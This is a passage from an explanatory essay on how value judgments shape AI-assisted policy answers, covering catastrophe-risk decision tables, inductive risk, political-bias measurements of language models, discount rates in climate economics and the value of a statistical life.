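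These positions are closer than they look. Karger accepts that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from strangers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is so slow.

Some decisions can be made without choosing between the estimates. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold, yet when Hadshar's team asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A government can likewise look for policies that do acceptably well across the whole range of estimates.

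Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a country $20 trillion, and the government has three options. It can protect hospitals and power grids against cyberattack. It can prepare, which adds monitoring and the legal power to shut down dangerous systems quickly. Or it can restrict the most powerful AI now. For each one,

net benefit = ordinary benefits − cost + (probability of catastrophe × share of risk removed × $20 trillion)

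The table uses invented costs and effects, in billions of dollars. The last two probabilities are close to the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe.

| Policy | Cost | Ordinary benefits | Share of risk removed | Net benefit at 0.1% | At 2% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 10 | 12 | 5% | +3 | +22 | +122 |
| Prepare | 20 | 15 | 30% | +1 | +115 | +715 |
| Restrict | 300 | 0 | 50% | −290 | −100 | +900 |

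Restricting is the best option if the probability is 12%, but a costly mistake if it is 2%. At all three probabilities, preparing is better than doing nothing, and it never falls more than $185 billion short of the best option, while restricting can fall $293 billion short. The government could also work out that restricting pays for itself only if the probability is above 3%, so it needs to know only whether the probability is above that threshold, not the exact figure. That doesn't help much here, because the superforecasters' and experts' estimates are on opposite sides of 3%.

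The shares of risk removed are also guesses that nobody can check. If all three shares were zero, preparing would lose $5 billion and restricting would lose $300 billion, but protecting would still gain $2 billion from fewer ordinary cyberattacks. The government could estimate that gain from later evidence. If restricting raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it probably would, no probability of catastrophe could justify restricting.

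The choice also depends heavily on the assumed loss of $20 trillion. If a government put the loss at $1,000 trillion, perhaps because it counted future generations, restricting would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.06%, and would beat doing nothing in every column. The two governments could therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about the policy.

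## Judging answers that rest on values

Value judgments affect not only how a government acts on a catastrophe estimate but also answers that look purely factual. Suppose a ministry asks a language model which of two equally expensive tutoring programmes works better. Trials show these gains in test scores:

| | Weaker half of pupils | Stronger half of pupils | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points |
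| Programme B | 5 points | 1 point | 3 points |

The model's answer is that A works better, but the ministry could accept every number in the table and still prefer B. The answer assumes that test scores are the outcome that matters, while the ministry may care more about how many pupils stay in school. It also gives every pupil's gain the same weight. If a point gained by a weaker pupil is worth two gained by a stronger one, B is better. Finally, the answer depends on a judgment about how much evidence is enough. If researchers have tested A in one trial and B in six, a cautious ministry might choose B even though its measured effect is smaller.

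### How much evidence is enough

The amount of evidence to demand looks like a technical matter for scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it is partly a moral one:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
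4. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgment, so scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the argument to animal studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators use such studies to decide how much of a chemical to allow in the environment. Suppose researchers give a chemical to 50 rats and find tumours in seven of them, compared with two in an unexposed group of 50. If the chemical were harmless, chance would put at least seven of the nine tumours in the exposed group about 8% of the time. Researchers who tolerate a 10% risk of a false alarm will therefore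 report a significant effect, while those who tolerate only 5% will not. The stricter standard misses more real dangers but imposes fewer needless costs on industry. Testing more rats would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of just 200.

A regulator's values determine how likely the danger must be before it makes sense to restrict the chemical. Let p be the probability that the chemical is dangerous, H the harm done by leaving a dangerous chemical alone, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. If a restriction removes the danger, it has the lower expected loss when

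p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose two regulators agree that p is 20%. One thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. That justifies restricting the chemical at any probability above 5%, so this regulator restricts it. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which justifies a restriction only above 50%, and so leaves the chemical alone.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) concluded that scientists should therefore report the 20% probability and leave the decision to others. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a veterinarian who wants to inoculate a monkey. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not suit both of them, but they can both use the same probability that the batch is safe.

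Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and so must have judged the evidence for it to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the need for a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability.

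Douglas objects, more practically, that value judgments affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides for that study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, the seven pathologists had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who treats every borderline growth as cancer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved this, because the higher doses caused liver damage that was visible on the slides.

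Researchers also had to decide what the lowest dose showed. Rats on that dose did not have significantly more tumours than unexposed rats. This could mean that dioxin has a threshold below which it causes no cancer. But if the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain half an extra case on average, too few to detect. The same increase in a city of a million people would mean 10,000 extra cases. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable dioxin levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

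Philosophers still dispute whether Jeffrey's reply succeeds. It works for the final decision, since a probability is more useful than a verdict to people with different values. But a regulator who sees only "20%" can't tell how the pathologists counted borderline growths or whether the analyst assumed a threshold. A language model can help by recalculating the probability for each tumour count, with and without a threshold, which it can do easily. If the results range from 5% to 40%, the regulator knows that the probability depends heavily on those judgments.

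### What can be checked in a value-laden answer

We can check the factual premises of a value-laden answer as we would any other factual claim. A new trial can show whether programme B raises weaker pupils' scores by five points. We can also check whether the answer's values are explicit, including which outcome counts, how much weight different people get and what evidence is required.

Another useful check is whether a model treats two cases alike when they differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involved different countries. One Qwen3.5 model rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the countries in 22.3% of the pairs, and another did so in 14.2%. The other models did so in at most 2.8%.

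A model should also give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models, 1,000 times each, about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time, so any one answer was a poor guide to the next. The other model, o1-mini, advised pulling it 99.2% of the time, but a stable answer can still be wrong, as with repeated data analyses.

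Consistency is harder to judge when people disagree about whether two cases are alike. In the footbridge version of the problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man to his death. GPT-4o never advised this. Some people would call its answers inconsistent, because in both cases one person dies to save several. Others think pushing someone is morally different from pulling a lever. Checking consistency works best when the cases differ only in details that almost everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

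None of these checks can show whether a weaker pupil's point is worth two of a stronger pupil's, or whether a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. Moral realists hold that at least some moral questions have true answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so a model could be right or wrong about them. Others deny this, for example because they think moral statements express attitudes or are true only relative to a culture. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that claims about AI as a moral expert assume that moral expertise is possible, which depends on this debate. Neither side has an agreed test, because realists disagree about which answers are true and how to find out, and their opponents don't think there is an independent truth to test against.

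Training a model on experts' judgments doesn't avoid the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could at best predict what one of them would say.

### Ratings of moral advice

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a separate test, 501 Americans rated the moral explanations of an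 older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly above those of ordinary people.

Style may explain part of the result, since GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), an earlier study from the Wharton business school, gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate in order to remove this difference. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 18 ethics experts, 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online rated the advice without knowing who had written it. On average, they found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's equally useful. The two studies also used different models and raters, so style may not be the only reason their results differ.

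Even if the answers matched perfectly in style, raters who call advice "morally correct" would only be reporting that they agree with it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, sees no reason to assume that crowd workers' quick judgments are more reliable than Appiah's considered one. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. We can find those mistakes by working out the right answer, but we have no such method for Appiah's dilemmas.

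### Measurements of political slant

In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that political bias usually means a departure from neutrality instead. It argues that neutrality is poorly defined, and that political bias is therefore poorly defined too. Researchers have therefore had to choose something else to measure.

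Some studies measure how much models agree with a party or ideology. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views with the parties' positions. The models agreed more with left-leaning parties, and this tendency was strongest in the larger models. Such results can depend heavily on the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, in 300 configurations and 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the instructions and the answer format all significantly changed their positions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to eleven models, with 30 variations of the prompts. It also found a considerable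 left lean, but concluded that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the lean of some models.

Other researchers ask people what they think of the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues where the dispute is mainly about values, such as abortion and gun control. The table shows average approval for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

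| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-sided answer is the most neutral by this definition. Stray and colleagues value it because both sides can trust the source, but they don't claim it is correct. One participant disliked a two-sided answer about school vouchers because they thought vouchers were simply wrong and there was no other side to consider. If that participant is right about vouchers, the low rating was deserved, but the approval scores can't show who is right.

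AI developers mostly measure whether a model treats opposing political views alike, using another model as the grader. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives to see whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics and penalised five faults, including one-sided coverage, stating political opinions as the model's own, and refusing to answer without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score.

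A model can score well on one measure of symmetry and poorly on another, for example if it helps both sides but attaches more caveats to one of them. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran newer models on Anthropic's test and on their own test of whether a model uses the same tone and framing for both sides. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test and 38% on theirs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and 40.5%.

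Both tests also depend on which pairs someone chooses. Phan and colleagues pair socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, and they lower a model's score if its tone differs within a pair. But if one member of a pair had done more harm, an accurate answer would treat the two differently and score lower.

None of these measures tests whether an answer is correct. In Britain in 1800, an answer could have done well on all of them while supporting factory work for young children, which nearly everyone now thinks is wrong.

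| What the test measures | A bad answer that could score well |
|---|---|
| Approval | "Yes", if most raters of the time approved of child labour |
| Agreement | "Yes", if the party used for comparison supported it |
| Symmetry | Two equally persuasive essays, one for and one against |

These measurements are still useful for other purposes. A government might reasonably refuse to buy a model that helps one party's supporters more than another's. But a score of 97% isn't evidence that the model's advice on school vouchers is right.

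### Rerunning the answer under rival values

A reader who can't check an answer's values can still find out whether they matter. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about which value judgments "are being and might have been made". With a language model, this takes a few minutes:

1. Ask the model to list the value premises behind its recommendation, separately from the factual ones. Check the list for the outcome, the weights and the standard of evidence, because the model may leave some out.
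2. Write down rival premises that people affected by the decision actually hold.
3. Rerun the question in a new session for each rival, with the same facts, and see whether the recommendation changes.
4. If it does, ask for the point at which it changes.

For the tutoring programmes, the results might look like this:

| Value premise | Score for A | Score for B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
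| Every pupil's gain counts equally | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Stronger pupils' gains count double | 4.7 | 2.3 | A |
| Weaker pupils' gains count double | 3.3 | 3.7 | B |
| Only weaker pupils' gains count | 2.0 | 5.0 | B |
| Equal weights, but at least two trials required | Excluded | 3.0 | B |

The scores are weighted averages of the gains. The recommendation switches from A to B when a point gained by a weaker pupil counts for more than about 1.67 points gained by a stronger one. The ministry therefore needs to decide only whether the weight is above or below 1.67. If B had scored higher in every row, the ministry could have chosen it without settling the weights. In a cost-benefit analysis, the premises to vary would include the discount rate and the price put on risks to life.

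Giving the model an explicit premise, such as "count weaker pupils' gains double", is better than asking it to answer as a socialist or a conservative. Chatterjee found that telling models to adopt an authoritarian-left persona failed to move most of them in the intended direction on the social scale. A persona can also change a model's factual claims along with its values, as happened when Miao and colleagues gave AI agents political views. Readers can catch this by comparing the factual claims across runs, and discarding any run in which the model has changed programme B's gains as well as their weight. Repeating each run several times will show whether a new recommendation comes from the new premise or from chance, as it could have with GPT-4o and the trolley problem.

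A recommendation that stays the same in every rerun can still be wrong, because all the premises may omit the same thing. Every row in the table counts only test scores, so if programme B makes pupils hate school, the reruns won't show it. People who oppose the recommendation are more likely to notice such a gap, which is a good reason to let them write some of the rival premises.

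## Checking the discount rate in an AI analysis

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst scales down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. When a policy's costs come now and its benefits come decades later, this rate can affect the conclusion more than all the other premises. If a finance ministry asks a language model whether a carbon tax is worth its cost, the analysis has to use a discount rate, even if none appears in the answer.

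The arithmetic is compound interest run backwards:

present value = future amount / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate after inflation and t is the number of years. The table shows what $1,000,000 of future damage is worth today.

| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820,000 | $138,000 | $19,000 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $52,000 | $2,700 |
| 7% | $508,000 | $1,150 | $1.33 |

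At a discount rate of 2%, a government should pay up to $138,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, but at 7% it should pay less than $1,200. Using 2% instead of 7% multiplies the present value of damage in 100 years by about 120, but of damage in ten years by only 1.6. A ministry can therefore check the rate less carefully in an analysis of road repairs than in one of climate policy.

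### The Ramsey rule

Many analysts build the discount rate from a rule that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Under this rule, a future dollar can count for less than a present one for two reasons. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar does them less good, and society may care less about benefits just because they come later.

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times today's. Suppose also that the good an extra dollar does falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power η. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from a dollar. If η is 2, they get a quarter as much. Finally, the analyst multiplies all welfare t years from now by e^(−δt), where δ is the rate of pure time preference. A dollar in year t is then worth this fraction of a dollar today:

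e^(−δt) × (e^(gt))^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The discount rate is therefore

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is the rate at which future costs and benefits are discounted only because they come later, plus the growth rate times η, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

Growth is an empirical matter that statisticians will eventually measure, though too late to help the ministry. Pure time preference, δ, is an ethical matter, because no measurement can show how much less a person's suffering counts because it happens in 2126. Some experts also include in δ the yearly chance that humanity dies out and nobody is left to benefit, which is a factual matter, but nobody can check an estimate of that probability. The remaining term, η, is partly empirical and partly ethical. Economists can estimate it from how people behave with their own money, but applying the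 result to rich and poor generations also requires judging that society should treat inequality between generations in the same way.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these values is between Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, and William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's rate as 1.4% and Nordhaus's as 4.5%. Stern's inputs are well known. For Nordhaus, the table uses his δ and η from the same period and the growth rate that brings the total to 4.5%.

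| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1,000,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | $12,300 |

Stern's discount rate of 1.4% makes distant damage about twenty times as important as Nordhaus's rate of 4.5% does. Spending $100,000 to prevent this damage is a bargain at Stern's rate but a waste at Nordhaus's. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in climate policy. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts that Stern concluded governments should cut emissions aggressively and rapidly, while Nordhaus concluded they should act moderately and slowly. Different growth forecasts account for at most 0.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between the two rates, so a perfect forecast would have left most of the disagreement unresolved.

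The numbers reflect a disagreement about method. Stern took the prescriptive position, which derives the rate from what we owe future people. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count people's welfare for less because they live later. Market interest rates can't settle what we owe future people, because those rates reflect how living people trade off their own present and future, without any input from people born in 2100.

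Nordhaus took the descriptive position, which derives the rate from what investments earn. If a government invested the $100,000 at 4.5% a year instead of preventing the damage, the money would grow to about $8.2 million in a century. The people of that time could pay for the $1 million of damage and keep more than $7 million, so anyone who cares about them should prefer the investment.

This argument is powerful if somebody leaves the money invested for a hundred years and then gives it to the people who suffer the damage. No government has promised to do so. The descriptive position also requires choosing which investment's return to use. Drupp and colleagues cite average worldwide returns since 1900, after inflation, of about 0.8% on short-term government bills and 1.8% on government bonds. Shares have earned more, at more risk.

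The prescriptive position also has a difficulty, because the present generation may have to make enormous sacrifices for future people if δ is zero and there are very many of them. One philosopher in a later survey thought it morally acceptable to give more weight to people "nearer and dearer" to us. Each position has a serious argument behind it, and the two partly address different questions: whether other investments would help future people more, and how much, if anything, we should give up for them.

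### What agreement among experts can establish

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numerical answers. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers the same questions.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median recommended rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean recommended rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
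| Median δ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average weight on ethics rather than market returns | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Would be comfortable recommending 2% | 77% | All but one |

The philosophers' figures are uncertain because only 15 of the 29 who replied gave any numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers. Individual economists' recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%.

Experts can accept a rate they wouldn't recommend, so the last row shows less agreement than it seems to. If one expert accepts anything from 0% to 2% and another anything from 2% to 4%, both accept 2%, although one might prefer 1% and the other 3%. This explains only part of the agreement, because 2% was also the economists' most common recommendation. But the experts reached it through different reasoning, as described in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje et al., 2023), and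 their reasons matter if circumstances change. If economic growth stopped for good, an expert with a δ of zero who follows the Ramsey rule would drop to 0%, while one who follows bond yields would still use whatever rate bonds paid.

Fewer than a fifth of the economists would accept a rate above 5%, so an analysis that uses 7% needs a special justification. Expert agreement can establish that 2% is defensible, but not that it is correct. Although experts on discounting know more than other people about growth, interest rates and what each δ implies, nobody has a record of being right about δ itself.

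### Uncertainty about the rate

The economists' own values for δ, η and g would give an average discount rate of about 3.5% under the Ramsey rule, more than a percentage point above the rate they recommended. They gave uncertainty as one reason for recommending a lower rate.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed why the discount rate matters so much over long periods. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Damage of $1,000,000 in 100 years is worth $370,000 today at 1% and $1,150 at 7%, so its expected value today is about $185,000. Discounting at the average rate, 4%, would give only $19,800. The single rate that gives the expected value is 1.7%. For damage in ten years it would be 3.5%, and for damage in 200 years 1.4%. The rate falls because the 7% case contributes less the further away the damage is, until almost all of the expected value comes from the 1% case.

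Christian Gollier, another economist, found that the same argument seems to support the opposite conclusion. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% and $868 at 7%. The average is $435, the result of a steady 6.3%, so uncertainty appears to raise the rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved this in 2010 by allowing for how much a dollar is worth to people in each case. The long-run rate then still falls, provided high or low rates tend to persist.

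In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, applied this idea by simulating 100,000 possible paths for the discount rate. The resulting schedule stays at 2.0% until 2079 and falls to 1.1% by 2164 (OMB 2023). Over one century, it raises the present value of our $1,000,000 modestly, from $138,000 to about $152,000.

Weitzman also applied the argument to differences of opinion, using the answers of 2,160 economists. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) does something similar with survey respondents' own values of δ and η across 76 countries, and finds that the spread of opinion greatly raises the estimated cost of emissions. Averaging over opinions is harder to defend than averaging over unknown future interest rates, which is ordinary forecasting. When two people disagree about what we owe our descendants, averaging treats their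 moral views as two possible states of the world, and somebody has to decide how much weight each view gets.

### The official US rate

The US government has changed its recommended discount rates twice in recent years. In Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance, OMB told agencies to use 3% to represent how people trade present for future consumption, and 7% to represent returns on private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced both with 2%. Bergeson & Campbell explain that OMB used nearly the same method that had produced the 3%, but with newer data. Ten-year Treasury securities had yielded an average of 1.7% after inflation over 30 years, and using a different inflation index added 0.3 percentage points.

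On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new circular and reinstate the old one. The order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), contains no evidence about interest rates.

Measurement played a part in this history, because bond yields had fallen since 2003. But no measurement required OMB to look at bonds instead of private investment, and none justified going back to 3% and 7% less than fifteen months later. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank that criticized the low rate, urged OMB to admit that setting the rate was "a normative policy choice". The Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis' *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (2024) reports that Cary Coglianese, one of OMB's peer reviewers, objected to having a single rate because it would convey "a false sense of precision".

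The discount rate has a large effect on the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Nesje and colleagues note that raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the first Trump administration's estimate to a seventh, and that New York State's estimate rose from $40 to $125 a tonne when the state lowered its rate from 3% to 2%. Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the federal figure under President Biden was $190.

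The federal government now has no uniform figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies they would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, and listed the choice of discount rate among the uncertainties that make such values misleading. The uncertainty is real, but an analysis that leaves the damage out of its total treats it as zero, which is lower than any discount rate would make it. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that repealing vehicle emission standards would save over $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure included none of the standards' benefits. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the repeal will instead cost Americans more than $700 billion over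 about 25 years.

Several official US discount rates coexist in 2026, so "the official US rate" is too vague a source for a model to cite. The government uses 7% to account for savings from deregulation, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. The rate for federal water projects is 3.25%, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). OMB (2026) publishes other rates for leasing decisions and states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis. A model could accurately cite a rate that is wrong for the question, or cite the 2% rate that OMB has withdrawn.

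### The rates in language models' choices

Researchers have started to measure how language models weigh present against future rewards, though mostly with small sums. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after a month, six months, a year or five years. It tested interest rates from 1% to 20% and inferred the rate that best fit each model's choices.

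Some models do not have a stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one did not fit normal discounting. In normal discounting, a bigger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less attractive.

Even a stable discount rate for short delays may be a poor guide to the rate for long ones. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, as human choices often do, and that such curves fitted larger models better. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward after t years keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value. If k is 0.05, a one-year delay reduces the value by the same amount as a constant annual rate of 5%. After a century, though, the hyperbolic curve leaves 17% of the value and the constant rate leaves less than 1%. Nobody could tell from the one-year choices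 whether a model would apply the hyperbolic curve or the constant rate to a carbon tax.

These experiments are about personal rewards, and none shows which rate a model would pick for a public project lasting a century. There are two reasons to be wary of its default. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model said it chose between amounts of about 20 cents by estimating a discount rate common in experiments on people. The model may not have chosen that way, but a rate typical of impatient individuals would be a poor basis for climate policy. Published research may also lead a model to choose high rates. *Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that the literature on the social cost of carbon assumes more impatience than surveyed experts recommend.

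To check a model's discount rate more directly, a ministry can ask its own policy question in ten new sessions, without suggesting a rate, and note which rate the model uses each time.

### Finding the rate at which the answer flips

Some analyses apply a discount rate without stating it. If a model adds up costs and benefits over a century without discounting them, it has used a rate of 0%. If it stops counting in 2050, it has given everything later a value of zero. Once the reader has found the rate, the model should give its source. This could be a market return for a specified asset and period, values of δ, η and g, or a government's guidance, along with whether that guidance is still in force and covers this kind of decision.

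The next step is to recompute the result at three rates that people defend, then find the rate at which the recommendation changes. Suppose a model recommends two projects that each cost $100 million now. A flood barrier would prevent $4 million of damage every year for 100 years. Sealing a waste dump would prevent a single leak, 100 years from now, that would do $1 billion of damage.

| Discount rate | Net benefit of the barrier | Net benefit of sealing the dump |
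|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$72 million | +$38 million |
| 3% | +$26 million | −$48 million |
| 7% | −$43 million | −$99 million |
| Recommendation flips at | 3.9% | 2.3% |

The barrier is worth building at any rate from 1% to 3%, a range that contains a rate acceptable to 92% of the economists in Drupp and colleagues' survey. Someone who insists on 7%, or on Nordhaus's 4.5%, can still object, but the ministry now knows that agreeing would mean accepting a rate that high. The case for sealing the dump depends on which rate is chosen within the range where experts disagree, so the model should not present that case as a finding.

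The flip rate also shows how much the factual estimates matter. If the leak would do $2 billion of damage, the recommendation flips at a discount rate of 3.0%, and if it would do $500 million, at 1.6%. Getting the damage wrong by a factor of two matters about as much as moving the discount rate by 0.7 percentage points.

*Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (2025) argues that regulations which pass even at high discount rates are more certain to be worthwhile. This is true when the costs come first, so a high rate then works as a safety margin. When the harm comes last, as with the decision to create the dump, a high rate makes the project look better by giving the later harm less weight. A project with costs at both ends, such as a nuclear plant that someone must eventually dismantle, can have two flip rates, failing at very low and very high rates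 and passing in between. The reader should therefore ask for results across the whole range of rates as well as the flip rate.

Changing the discount rate in one cell of a spreadsheet may not be enough. The climate model behind *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the rate twice, first to find the best policy and then to value the results of each policy. If an AI agent changes the rate only in the second step, a ministry that asked which plan is best under the new rate will instead learn how an old plan scores under it.

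If a decision still depends on the rate, the ministry can compare how far each option could fall short of the best one, as with the policies against an AI catastrophe, and pick the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes work by DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad that applies this method to climate policy, using an interval of rates that covers those in the literature. For the dump, with rates from 2% to 3%, sealing it could fall short by up to $48 million and leaving it alone by up to $38 million, so the ministry would leave it alone. With rates from 1% to 3%, leaving it alone could fall short by up to $270 million, so the ministry would seal it. The ministry still has to decide which rates to include in the interval.

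## Checking the value placed on lives in an AI cost-benefit analysis

After settling its discount rate, a ministry may ask a language model whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost. To weigh that cost against the deaths the rule prevents, the model needs a price for preventing a death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from the money people trade for small changes in their own risk of dying, not by judging what a person is worth.

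Suppose workers accept an extra $100 a year for jobs with an extra 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death. Among 100,000 such workers there will be about one extra death a year, and together the workers receive $10 million for bearing the risk:

value of a statistical life = payment / change in risk = $100 / (1/100,000) = $10 million

None of these workers would agree to certain death for $10 million. The figure applies only to small risks spread over many people, when nobody knows who will die.

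### Wages and surveys

In a wage study, economists compare pay and death rates across many jobs and estimate how much more the dangerous ones pay, after allowing for things like education and experience. The estimate can be too low or too high. If workers think the extra risk is only half as large as it is, the estimate will be half the value they place on safety. Dangerous jobs also attract people who mind danger less than most, which lowers the estimate too. But these jobs tend to be dirty and exhausting, and if part of the extra pay compensates for that, the estimate will be too high.

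In a survey, economists ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Surveys can cover retired people and risks unrelated to work, such as dirty air. But nobody actually has to pay, so the answers may be too high, and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Someone might offer $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and only $60 to remove a risk of 5 in 100,000. The first answer implies a value of $5 million per life and the second $1.2 million.

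Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* cites a review of 277 such studies from 49 countries and argues that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for making policy. But averaging the studies' results would not remove a bias that most of them share.

### What people accept and what a government should pay

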